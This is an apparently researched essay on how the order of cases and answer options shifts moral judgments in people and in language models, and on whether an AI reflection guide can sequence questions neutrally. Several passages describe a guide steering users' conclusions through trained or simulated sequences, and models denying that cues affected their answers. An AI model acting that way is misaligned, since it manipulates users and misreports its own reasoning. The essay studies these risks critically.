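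The order of the options had a bigger effect on refusals. When asked about pushing someone off the footbridge, o3 refused to answer 55% of the time with "Yes or No" and 28% with "No or Yes", while its share of no answers rose from 40% to 66%. Its share of yes answers only went from 5% to 6%, so counting those alone would have missed the effect. GPT-4o, given the same prompt and using the same model version, said yes to pulling the lever 30% of the time on one day and 14% nine days later, so a fair comparison of two orders has to run both at the same time.

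Swapping the options can't show why an answer changes. In a yes/no question, the verdict, the word "yes" and a place on the page usually go together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and 20 dilemmas. Each question started a new conversation. A model with a settled view should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", or the other way round. For each order of the options, Huang calculated:

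bias = P(model supports the action when "yes" supports it) − P(model supports the action when "no" supports it)

The bias is zero if the form of the answer makes no difference, and negative if the model leans towards "no" whatever the question. Comparing the two orders then splits the bias into two parts:

- position effect = ½ × (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first)
- word effect = ½ × (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first)

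Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias when "yes" came first, at −0.91. A tendency to answer "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a tendency to choose whichever option came second accounted for −0.21. In most dilemmas, it therefore tended to say "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, looked much better on this test. With reasoning turned off, its bias was −0.08, which could be chance. But Huang also replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning. The model then leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1, whether that answer meant approving of the action or opposing it. More reasoning reduced this to 0.22. Reversing the options can't reveal a tendency to agree with the question, because the tendency is present in both orders.

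Reasoning removed some effects and left others. At its highest setting, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's pull towards the second option from 0.13 to 0.02, but the model still leaned towards one of the two words. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small effects of every kind. Huang doesn't treat this as proof that the model is robust, because a model can be susceptible to the form of a question without showing it in dilemmas where it leans strongly one way. Huang describes this with a formula:

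P(model supports the action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated from ratings instead of yes/no answers. The form of the question shifts the stance by m in one direction or the other, and s measures how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is evenly torn (θ = 0), it supports the action 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. If it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The form shifts the stance equally in both cases, but the answers change much less in the second. Opus 5's answers switched so abruptly between yes and no that its susceptibility to the form of the question couldn't be reliably estimated from the dilemmas in the test. People are likely to ask an AI guide about questions that are hard to settle, so an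 average over well-known dilemmas could underestimate how much the form of a question affects the guide's answers.

Letting models answer freely avoids much of the effect of option order. Huang had models say in their own words what they would do, then had other models classify the decisions. The models chose one of the two actions in 97.5% of cases, and their decisions agreed well with their ratings. An AI guide usually talks to its user in free text too. But its developers may have the model choose the next question from a numbered menu that the user doesn't see, and the order of the options could affect that choice.

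### Viewpoint and format

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They then altered each post while keeping the conflict the same. Most of the changes don't concern order, but they help show how large an order effect is compared with other kinds of instability. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as much as the models varied on identical text. Retelling the story from a different viewpoint changed 24.3%.

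The researchers varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its verdict, but they didn't reorder cases or answer options.

| Model | Disagreed with itself in three identical runs | Changed verdict with viewpoint | Changed verdict when explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 22.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 27% |
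| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30.2% | 30% |

The last column probably overstates the effect on ordinary posts. It comes from 100 posts, which the researchers chose so that half had verdicts blaming everyone or no one. Those verdicts are less common in the full collection and change much more easily. Even with reasoning, models of that period (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) changed 19.4% of their verdicts across different prompt formats.

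In the experiment, retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Ana tells her story in the first person, but a guide may condense it into notes about "the user" and work from those. If the notes have a similar effect, the guide's view of who is at fault could change even though Ana has said nothing new.

### The order of two cases in one prompt

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the order of two options affects models' moral judgments. The researchers showed models two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse, then repeated the question with the descriptions swapped. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the study used six sets of descriptions, from the most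 to the least severe.

The study tested whether five models' choices were transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking of the principles can explain its choices. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. In 36 of 60 tests, the options each model favoured fitted a single ranking.

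Changing the order of the descriptions changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons (five models, six sets each). In eight of these, the model's choices fitted a ranking in one order but not in the other. In the rest, the two orders produced different rankings, or the choices failed to form a ranking in different ways. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three sets and DeepSeek for one, while the other three models' results changed in every set.

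The figure of 26 out of 30 may overstate the effect of order, because even a small change in ranking counts. If a model rates two violations as almost equally bad, a tiny shift can swap them. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

The test also doesn't fully separate pair order from option order. The descriptions were labelled 1 and 2, and the model answered with a number, so a tendency to answer "1" would look the same as the first case influencing how the model understood the second. A test equivalent to the human experiments would ask the model to rate each case separately. The results don't show how these models behave with reasoning turned on, which reduced the position effect in some of Huang's tests.

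Averaging over both orders made the models look more principled than they were. When Wasson and colleagues combined all the sets and orders, every model except Llama produced a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Counterbalancing measures a model's average tendency, but a person talking to an AI guide gets only one order.

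*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the order of presentation within a scenario, such as whether a man came first, strongly affected the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and that the effect varied with the profession in the scenario. In an earlier study with people, order made no detectable difference. So a sequence with no detectable effect on people might still affect an AI guide.

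### Carry-over from earlier in the conversation

The best evidence of carry-over in moral judgments comes from a check on another experiment, in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). Models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of behavior such as heavy drinking or smoking. The models rated how responsible this patient was and decided whether to give the kidney to one of the two or choose between them at random. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some both with and without reasoning.

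In the main experiment, each model went through many versions of the story in one long session, with its earlier answers still in view. In the check, every question came in a new conversation. The models chose at random 83% of the time in the long sessions and 64% of the time in the new conversations. Ratings differed between the two formats by an average of 0.44 points on a five-point scale and 0.56 on a seven-point scale, though not consistently in one direction. The main conclusion, that models blame patients for their behaviour but mostly do not let that decide who gets treated, held in both formats. But a difference of 19 percentage points matters to someone consulting a guide about one decision.

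The comparison shows that history influenced the answers, but not which part of the history did. The long sessions contained both earlier stories and earlier questions about the same patients. Rating whether it's fair to hold drinking against someone could affect the next answer even if no other story came before it. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't compare different orders, only answers given with and without history.

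*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the influence of earlier verdicts more directly. Twelve models answered yes/no questions about whether code was ready to use, whether a comment was appropriate for a forum, or whether a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 others, of which either 90% had been answered "yes" or 90% had been answered "no". The earlier answers shifted the models' new answers towards the majority by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for questions on which the model was already uncertain, and five earlier answers had as large an effect as 50. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both showed an effect of 0.17 standard deviations.

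A history of "no" answers was about 1.5 times as influential as a history of "yes" answers. This looks like the human asymmetry, in which condemning Push affects Switch more than approving of Switch affects Push. But even an evenly mixed history moved the models towards "no", so they may simply have drifted that way as the conversation went on. About 7% of responses couldn't be classified as yes or no. Under the least favourable assumption about those responses, the overall effect nearly disappears.

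Temkit recommends a new conversation for every item. An AI guide can't do this with its user, because it has to remember what they've said. But it could send a case to a separate copy of the model whenever it needs a judgment that shouldn't depend on the earlier discussion.

Earlier information about a person can also affect a model's later judgments. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, had language models decide what a character should do, for example how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first described something good, neutral or bad the character had done in an unrelated situation. The models' choices changed with how good or bad the earlier deed was. Everything was in one prompt and the models hadn't judged the earlier deed, so they weren't being influenced by a previous verdict of their own. But the result suggests that if Ana mentions early on that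 she once lied to her father, this might affect how a guide treats her later questions about something else.

Studies of longer sequences don't isolate order. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, dilemmas that escalate over five steps, and kept the models' earlier choices in the prompt. The weight models gave different values changed between steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, favoured fairness more strongly by the end. But the dilemmas also became more extreme at every step, which could explain the change even if earlier choices had no influence. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of when models recommend deception, lists the effect of presenting dilemmas in a sequence as untested.

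None of these studies gave a model Push then Switch in one conversation and Switch then Push in another, and compared the verdicts. The experiment would be inexpensive. It would also improve on the human version in one way, because human experiments have to compare different people, while researchers can restart the same model as many times as they like and measure how often it gives each verdict in each order.

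Researchers studying AI guides should test the model's summaries and questions as well as its verdicts. They could write two transcripts in which a user makes the same statements about the same cases in a different order, then have the model summarize each transcript and propose the next question. If the summaries consistently give more weight to whatever the user said first, the guide could pass an order effect back to the user even when its own ratings don't depend on order.

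### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can make a model's verdicts more stable without necessarily improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments the model preferred. The researchers then tested the trained model on other material. They also tried the simpler method of putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt.

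| Measure | Original model | After training | Original model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the number of verdicts that changed with option order. The model also gave more direct advice, but it accepted users' framing slightly more often and became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. The four examples made verdicts even more stable and made the model side with the narrator less often, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, which would be a serious fault in a guide. If Ana asks how to tell her brother that he has to look after their father,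 a good guide might ask whether he has to, while a model that accepts her framing would help her write the message.

Becoming more stable on one task also didn't make the model more stable on another. The researchers had it compare 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders and choose the better one. Its preference changed with the order in about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards. A guide deciding which consideration deserves attention next is doing something closer to comparing arguments than to giving a verdict on a dilemma. The larger Gemma-4 31B changed its preference in about 10% of pairs, so the problem may be smaller in more capable models.

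Reordering tests are better at revealing faults in a model's moral judgment than at showing that it would guide people well. If a model's verdict changes when only the order of the options changes, at least one of its answers depended on something irrelevant. Passing shows much less, since a model that always advised letting the five die would pass every test of this kind.

Some of what a guide does should depend on order, because its next question should respond to what the person has just said. If Ana says that she could never kill anyone, the guide should ask about that. But its final assessment shouldn't depend on order. If Ana and Ben discuss the same cases in different orders and give the same reasons, the guide's summaries should give those reasons the same weight.

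## Whether a guide can choose a sequence without steering, and what random order achieves

The case that a reflection guide can't avoid steering has four steps:

1. A guide has to present cases, questions and arguments in some sequence.
2. Some people would reach a different conclusion if they met the same material in a different sequence.
3. So whatever sequence the guide picks for one of these people, another choice would have led that person to a different conclusion.
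4. To change someone's conclusion through one's choices is to steer them, whether or not one intends it. So the guide steers these people whatever it does.

The first step is hard to deny. The second is less secure than it looks, because nobody has tested whether it holds at the end of a long conversation. The second step also applies only to people whose conclusion depends on the order of the questions. So the argument shows only that a guide will steer some of its users, and usually nobody can tell which ones.

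Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria*, an extract from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, makes a similar argument with an invented example. Carolyn runs the food service for a city's schools and finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25% by rearranging them. She has to choose some arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein consider whether she could arrange the food so that children pick what they would choose on their own, but it isn't clear that there is any such choice, because what children choose depends on the arrangement.

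Ana has the same problem when she compares two cases. If she judged only Switch, no other case could influence her verdict. But to decide whether Switch and Push differ morally, she has to think about both, and she has to meet one first. There may be no order-free conclusion to compare hers with, so "changing her conclusion" in the argument can only mean that another sequence would have led to a different one.

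### Three meanings of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether a government can be neutral between different ideas of a good life, and their distinctions are useful here. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates a government's intentions, the policy it adopts and the policy's effects, and a claim of neutrality can be about any of them. For a reflection guide, people might mean three things:

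- **No intention to favour a conclusion.** The guide doesn't choose a sequence in order to lead the user to a particular view.
- **No favoured conclusion on average.** Across many users, its way of choosing doesn't push conclusions in one direction.
- **No effect on the individual.** This user would have reached the same conclusion under any other sequence the guide might have chosen.

A guide can easily have no intention to favour a conclusion, but this is a weak test of neutrality. Patten gives the example of a state that establishes an official church only to strengthen its own authority. The legislators have no view about whether the religion is true, yet most people would say that the policy isn't neutral. Similarly, a developer might have a guide always open with Push because a vivid story keeps users interested. The developer has no opinion about sacrificing one person for five, but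 many users will judge Switch more harshly as a result.

A language model may also lean towards a conclusion without anybody having planned it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* describes a test that adds a short cue pushing a model towards one option, then a matched cue pushing it towards the other. In two of the three sets of questions, one of them on moral dilemmas like the trolley problem, the researchers looked at situations where a model had seemed neutral without a cue. In about 40% of these, the two cues had unequal effects. So a guide that looks balanced in an ordinary test may still follow a user more readily towards one side.

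Whether a guide can avoid favouring a conclusion on average depends on what the average is compared with. Random order gives every case the same chance of coming first, but it doesn't cancel out order effects, because they are lopsided. In Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's five-case experiment, Switch averaged 4.45 out of 6 when shown alone, 4.08 when it came first in a sequence, and 2.68 when it came last in the sequence that began with Push. Choosing between those two sequences at random would favour neither, but Switch would average about 3.4, roughly a point lower than when people never saw Push.

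Neutrality on average can't mean that every conclusion ends up equally popular, either. Patten describes a town that opens a sports field to everyone. If many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, the cricketers may never get a game together, but the town has still treated both groups equally. Patten therefore prefers what he calls neutrality of treatment, which concerns what a government provides to each group rather than how each group fares. A guide could follow this idea by giving both sides of a question the same number of cases and the same attention. Only one case can come first, though, so the closest the guide can get to equal treatment in the ordering is to give each case an equal chance of coming first.

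No method of choosing a sequence can guarantee that the choice won't affect a person's conclusion. If Ana would accept the doctrine of double effect after one of the available sequences and reject it after another, her conclusion depends on which one she gets, however the guide picks it. Ben would reach the same view in any order, so the guide's choice doesn't affect his conclusion.

*Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that true political neutrality in AI is neither feasible nor always desirable, but adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. On this view, a guide whose sequence decides the conclusion of one user in 20 is more neutral than one whose sequence decides it for one in five. Patten values neutrality because people have an interest in a fair opportunity to pursue their own aims, a reason that also fits a guide quite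 well. He treats neutrality as one consideration to weigh against others, so a guide might have good reason to give up some of it, for instance to avoid opening with a case that would distress the user.

### When a guide can predict where a sequence leads

Critics of nudging accept that every cafeteria layout influences customers, but they object to choosing a layout in order to influence them. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply that the difference between incidental and intended influence fades once the person choosing the layout can predict its effects.

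Ivanković and Moles compare two managers who arrange food for customers. Their version of Carolyn can predict fairly well what customers will choose under every layout open to her, including a random one or the one she inherited. Naïve Bill knows the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, a customer who dislikes being manipulated has a fair complaint, because Bill could have picked a layout without knowing what it would do. Carolyn can't do that, because she knows roughly what will follow from any layout she picks. Ivanković and Moles conclude that she can't avoid controlling the effects, so customers should judge her by what she promotes rather than by the fact that she arranged the food.

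In a further variation, the cafeteria fires Carolyn, and staff who lack her knowledge happen to put out the food in almost the same way. James, who knows as much as Carolyn did, then takes over and leaves everything where it is. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between her arranging the food and his leaving it in place. The developer of a reflection guide is in James's position if they learn that the default order makes users harsher about Switch and keep it because it was already there.

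In this argument, an effect that someone foresees counts much like one that they intend. The doctrine of double effect depends on distinguishing the two, so people who accept it have a reason to resist the argument. Suppose one guide starts with Switch because it is the simpler story, knowing that this will also produce milder verdicts, and another starts with Switch in order to produce them. Ivanković and Moles say that the difference between these guides matters less when the effect can be reliably predicted, but they don't say how much less. They also allow that intention might matter when somebody uses a harm as a means.

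Even someone who rejects the doctrine has a practical reason to keep the distinction. If Ana read Switch first and still judged it harshly, a guide that had chosen it as a simple opening would carry on as before, while a guide that had chosen it to get a mild verdict would look for a case that changed her mind. Foot's tram driver and judge differ in the same way, because only the judge needs another plan if the victim survives. A guide with a goal for Ana's conclusion will keep adjusting its choices to reach it, which makes it much more dangerous than one whose fixed habits happen to have side effects.

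Ivanković and Moles set a low standard for prediction. Carolyn only has to predict what her customers do as a group, and she can make occasional mistakes. The published order experiments already let a guide predict the results of a sequence that well for a few trolley cases. For most moral questions there is no such evidence, so today's guides probably resemble Bill more than Carolyn. That could change as developers collect conversations from many users. A guide that remembers months of conversations with Ana might also predict her individual responses, which Carolyn can't do for her customers.

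Research on much simpler choices suggests that a designed sequence influences people more when its designer can predict their choices well. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes an academic competition to influence people's choices through the timing of rewards. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the teams, participants chose between two options 100 times. Each option had exactly 25 rewards, and the teams controlled only when they appeared. In one track they fixed the schedule in advance, and in the other they could adapt it to each participant's choices. Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that schedules designed with quantitative models of choice influenced people more than schedules designed from general psychological principles.

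Choosing an option to earn a reward is very different from deciding whether it's wrong to kill. Participants also didn't find out what the other option would have paid, so the schedule changed what they learned as well as when they learned it. Users of a guide, by contrast, might read every case whatever the order. Still, the competition shows that a designer can favour one side even when both sides have equal totals.

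Developers also have a standard method for training a system to choose a whole series of actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses it to choose what kind of AI help a person gets with each task. The system earns rewards when people get the present task right and when they learn about the subject in the longer run. In reinforcement learning of this kind, training looks for the way of choosing that produces the highest expected value of:

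total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Because later rewards count, the system can learn to choose a step for its effect on how the person responds several steps later.

A developer could train a reflection guide in the same way, and what it learned would depend on the reward. Rewarding it whenever a user accepted the doctrine of double effect would be plain manipulation. Rewarding it when users report that a conversation settled the matter could also steer them, though it sounds more innocent. Suppose people feel more settled after giving Switch and Push the same verdict. Training would then favour sequences that start with Push, and the guide would steer people towards a moral view that nobody had chosen to promote.

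### Random order for 1,000 people

To give up control over the direction of influence, a developer can let chance choose the order. The 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman allows a rough calculation of what this would achieve. Among philosophers and other academics together, 24% gave Switch and Push equivalent ratings when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Suppose 1,000 people discuss the two cases with a guide and respond in the same way. If the guide tosses a coin for each person, about 500 get each order:

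500 × 0.24 + 500 × 0.45 = 120 + 225 = 345 equivalent ratings

The table compares this with other ways of choosing an order. The last two rows describe an imaginary guide that perfectly predicts how each person would respond to each order.

| How the guide chooses | Equivalent ratings among 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Switch first for everyone | 240 |
| Push first for everyone | 450 |
| At random for each person | about 345 |
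| For each person, to get as many as possible | 450 to 690 |
| For each person, to get as few as possible | 0 to 240 |

These last two rows contain ranges because the experiment compared separate groups. At one extreme, 240 people would give equivalent ratings in both orders, 210 only when Push came first, and 550 in neither order. At the other extreme, 240 people would give equivalent ratings only when Switch came first, 450 only when Push came first, and 310 in neither order. The first pattern is more plausible, because judging Push first generally makes people see the two cases as more alike. But if the true pattern lies anywhere between the extremes, a guide that tailored the order to each user could change the number of people who give equivalent ratings more than one that used the same order for everyone.

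Tossing a coin takes this power away, but individual users' conclusions still depend on order as much as before. At least 210 of the 1,000 people, or 21%, would have answered differently in the other order. In the more plausible pattern, about 105 of them treat the cases alike and the other 105 distinguish them because of how the coin landed.

Suppose Ben is one of these people. He might complain that somebody else controlled what he came to believe, or that his belief depends on something irrelevant to right and wrong. Random order addresses only the first complaint. One defender of randomizing, whom Ivanković and Moles quote, says that it leaves nobody "under anyone else's control". That's a benefit if Ben distrusts the company behind the guide, but a coin toss gives him no better reason to think that two killings are morally the same than the company's preference does.

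When a group reflects together, a randomly chosen order can decide the result for everyone. In the 2015 study, 46% of participants rated Drop and Switch equivalently when Switch came first, and 70% did when Drop came first. If an assembly of 100 people all judged the cases in the same order, then voted on whether the cases are morally equivalent in line with those ratings, the motion would fail with Switch first and pass easily with Drop first. A coin toss for the order would therefore decide the vote. Support would average 58% over many such assemblies, but any single assembly would be expected to land near 46% or 70%. The organisers could get closer to 58% by giving each order to half the members. Discussion might then narrow the gap between the halves, or one half might persuade the other.

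### What a shuffle leaves to the developer

Somebody still has to choose the cases that the guide shuffles. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) notes that political scientists worry about who controls a decision through the choice of evidence, its framing and the people included in the discussion. Suppose the pool contains Switch and four cases that most people condemn, such as Push and the organ transplant. In a fair shuffle, at least one of those four will come before Switch 80% of the time. A developer could therefore encourage harsh verdicts on Switch through the choice of cases, without changing the order.

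The number of possible orders also grows too fast for anyone to check them all. Four cases have 24 orders, but ten have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. If 1,000 people each got a random order of ten cases, together they would see less than 0.03% of the possible orders. Researchers could estimate the average effect of putting one case before another, but they couldn't establish that a conclusion holds in every order.

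However, a shuffle rarely produces a sequence that someone would choose for its effect. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel arranged five cases in small steps between Push and Switch. Those cases have 120 possible orders, and only two run steadily in one direction. If the small steps made the order effect in that experiment so large, random order would usually weaken it.

Random order can also make a conversation hard to follow. Thomson's loop case, in which the side track leads back towards the five, is confusing to someone who hasn't read about the ordinary side track. A shuffle will put an argument, an objection to it and a reply to the objection in the right order only one time in six. With two such arguments, it will put both in the right order one time in 36.

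A sensible compromise is to keep each argument together with its objection and reply, and shuffle only the order of these blocks. But then the developer decides what belongs in a block and what comes last within it. If people give extra weight to the last thing they hear, as in the belief-adjustment model, always ending with the reply will favor the argument. The developer could end half of the blocks with an objection instead.

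Ivanković and Moles have a more general doubt about randomizing. It's hard to imagine a random layout for a park, and a doctor explaining a diagnosis can hardly choose the wording at random. Even where randomizing is possible, it may produce a harmful arrangement. Someone could remove the harmful arrangements and draw from the rest, but that person would again be making choices about other people's choices, and might as well remove the useless ones too. For example, if Ana's mother died last week, a guide shouldn't open with a case about switching off a parent's life support just because it was drawn first. The objection is weaker against a guide that announces its exclusions in advance and draws from what is left, since anyone could check whether the exclusions favour one conclusion.

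### Balancing the order across users

A plain shuffle balances the orders only approximately, especially with few users. Researchers who want a more even spread use a fixed set of sequences and give each one to the same number of people. For four cases, A, B, C and D, these four sequences are enough to put every case in every position once:

| Sequence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
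| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

More usefully, each of the 12 possible pairs of consecutive cases, counting "A then B" and "B then A" separately, occurs exactly once in the set. So if carry-over comes only from the case immediately before, each case receives it from every other case equally often. For ten cases, the same method needs only ten of the 3.6 million possible orders.

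The balance doesn't extend much further. Suppose A is Switch and B is Push. Switch comes directly before Push only at the start of sequence 1, while Push comes directly before Switch only at the end of sequence 3, after people have read C and D. A researcher who compared those two groups couldn't tell whether a difference came from the order of Switch and Push, their position in the conversation, or the other two cases. The set is also unbalanced at longer distances, since A and C, for instance, never have exactly one case between them. And it omits 20 of the 24 possible orders, so it could miss an effect that depends on a particular run of three cases.

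Such a set is mainly useful to a developer for measuring how strongly a guide's sequence influences its users. It helps Ana no more than a coin toss would, because she still gets only one of the four sequences and doesn't learn what she would have concluded after the others.

### What pollsters and election officials can fix

Pollsters have long dealt with this problem. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. The usual explanation is that people who had just claimed a right for their own side felt they should grant it to the other.

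A pollster who randomized the order of the two questions would get about 55%, which matches the result of neither order. Wasson and colleagues found a similar problem with language models: some models' average moral rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets of questions. The example also shows that the first answer isn't always the better one. Many people would say that Americans gave a more considered answer once they had thought about fairness to both sides. A pollster should report both figures, because the gap between them is information about public opinion that the average leaves out.

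The order of names on a ballot has a smaller influence. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) describes it as small but well documented across whole populations. Ohio rotates the order of names from one precinct to the next, which let Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick compare results across precincts in its 1992 elections. In the races where order made a difference, candidates nearly always did better at the top of the list, by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

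Rotation solves the problem for elections much better than a single lottery would. Suppose two candidates would tie if order had no influence, and each gains 2.5 points by moving from second place to first. If officials draw one order for every ballot, the candidate listed first wins with 51.25% of the vote. If each candidate is listed first in half the precincts, the advantages cancel out and they tie. Some voters still choose a name because of its position on the ballot, but only the total decides the election.

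A reflection guide has both kinds of problem. If millions of people used it to think about a referendum, giving them the questions in different orders would limit its power to move the result in one direction, because errors would cancel out across the population. Varying the order would not protect Ana from an error in her decision about whether to care for her father at home, because nobody will average that decision with other people's.

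### Other remedies

Showing the cases side by side lets the user look back and forth between them, but the user still has to read one first. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues also found that judging cases together rather than separately changes verdicts.

A better option for most conversations is to go back to the first case. The guide asks Ana, who judged Switch and then Push, about Switch again, and asks Ben, who started with Push, about Push again. This removes updating effects, because both people have then judged each case while knowing about the other case. *Fallible but improvable* reports that repeated evaluation can also reduce inconsistency, but Ana may still stick to her first answer out of pride or habit.

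The guide could also repeat the exercise some weeks later in another order. Ana would need to have forgotten the first conversation for this to be informative, but the conversations in Lyu and colleagues' study still influenced people's judgments two weeks later. A changed answer wouldn't prove much either, because people change their answers for many reasons, and some in Li and colleagues' trial did so after only watching an unrelated video. Ana would still have some reason to think her conclusion is stable if she reached it twice, and would know that the question deserves more thought if she didn't.

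If Ana discusses Switch and then Push, and later discusses Push and then Switch, comparing her two conclusions can't show what she would have thought if she had started with Push. However long she waits between the conversations, they form a single sequence of four steps, and by the third step she has already read and judged both cases and perhaps defended a view on them.

Letting users choose the order takes the choice away from the company that runs the guide and respects people's authority over their own thinking. Tarvirdians and colleagues intended their agent to follow a related principle. If users say they have deliberately left something out, the agent should accept this and not try to change it. But most users don't know how the order of cases affects people, so they will be choosing more or less blindly, as Naïve Bill would with an unfamiliar layout. They may also start with the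 cases that support what they already believe. Letting users choose means that nobody else is responsible for the order's influence, except through the menu, but it doesn't reduce that influence.

A guide can also disclose the sequence and explain that it may matter. The evidence that this would reduce order effects is weak. In one of the legal-decision studies, most participants thought the first case hadn't influenced their second answer, so users may agree that order affects people and still believe it hasn't affected them. In the 2015 study, 62% of philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, and knowing about them didn't make people less susceptible. A warning during a conversation would be more specific than general knowledge, but no experiment described here has tested one.

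Ivanković and Moles discuss a critic who argues that people can overcome such influences, since asking them for reasons can reduce the effect of wording. They reply that attention runs out, and imagine a student called Jeff who studies the posters about food choices in his cafeteria for several days, then gets busy with exams and stops noticing them. Users of a guide would probably stop noticing a standard warning too. It might work better if the guide gave it rarely, when a user was about to make an important decision.

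A guide's own explanation of its choices isn't reliable disclosure either. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* found that models often recognised the cue in their instructions but denied that it had affected their answer. If Ana asks why the guide started with Push, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. A record of the sequence and the rule or random draw that produced it would be more useful because other people could check it.

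The most informative remedy would be to tell users which of their conclusions depend on the order of the questions. With data from enough other people, a guide could already do part of this. It could tell Ana that people in the 2015 study were nearly twice as likely to rate Switch and Push the same if they read Push first. That would give her an honest reason to reconsider how she compared them, though it wouldn't tell her whether her own answer depends on the order.

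To find that out, a guide could use what it knows about Ana to build a model of her, run the model through many sequences, and report which conclusions stayed the same. This would avoid the problem of memory, because the simulation can start afresh every time. But the results would apply to Ana only under some demanding assumptions. The guide would need to know what she thought before the conversation began, though its own questions may already have changed her views. The simulation would also have to respond to order as Ana does, rather than as the underlying language model does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* gives a reason to doubt this, since order strongly affected two models' answers in a task where it had no detectable effect on people's.

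Researchers could test simulations of this kind by simulating many people, predicting how many would change their answer in each order, and comparing the prediction with a real experiment. A match would show that the simulations are right about the group as a whole, but not that they are right about Ana, because nobody can observe what she would have said in the order she didn't get.

A simulation accurate enough to warn Ana that her conclusion depends on the sequence could also be used to steer her, because it could find a sequence that leads her to a chosen conclusion, if one exists. Developers could keep the two uses apart by drawing the order at random before the conversation and running the simulation only after Ana has reached a view, on a system that can't send anything back to the guide. She would then have to trust the developers to maintain that separation, or an outside auditor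 to check it.
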